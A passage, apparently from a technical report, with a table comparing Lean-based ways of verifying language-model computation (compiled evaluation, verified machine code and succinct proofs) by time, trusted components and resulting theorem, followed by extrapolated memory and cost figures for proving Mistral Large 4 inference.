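| Compiled evaluation, Lean | 33 minutes; 23 days | 3.6 hours; 150 days | Lean's compiler, its runtime and any replaced functions | The same theorem, with an added axiom |
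| Verified machine code | 80 s; 22 hours | 8.7 minutes; 6 days | Models of the processor and operating system, record of the run | A theorem that assumes the program printed its verdict |
| Succinct proof, ordinary verifier | 6 ms; 6 s | 0.03 to 0.35 s; 0.5 to 6 minutes | Hash function, protocol, verifier program | Nothing, unless someone adds the result as an assumption |
| Succinct proof, verifier in the kernel | Up to 1.4 days | 1.4 to 4 days | Hash function, protocol's soundness proof, link between weights and commitment | A theorem that the verifier accepts the proof |

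The figures for Mistral Large 4 are extrapolated from a model less than half its size. FlashProve needs about 290 GB of memory and 39 minutes to commit to the 400 billion parameters of Llama 4 Maverick, so Mistral Large 4, with 1.05 trillion, might take 1.7 hours and correspondingly more memory. *Sable* puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which implies about $2.50 an hour for the graphics processor. At that rate, proving 1,000 tokens of Mistral Large 4 would cost between 2 and 24 cents, and checking the proof in Lean's kernel would cost another $3 to $10.
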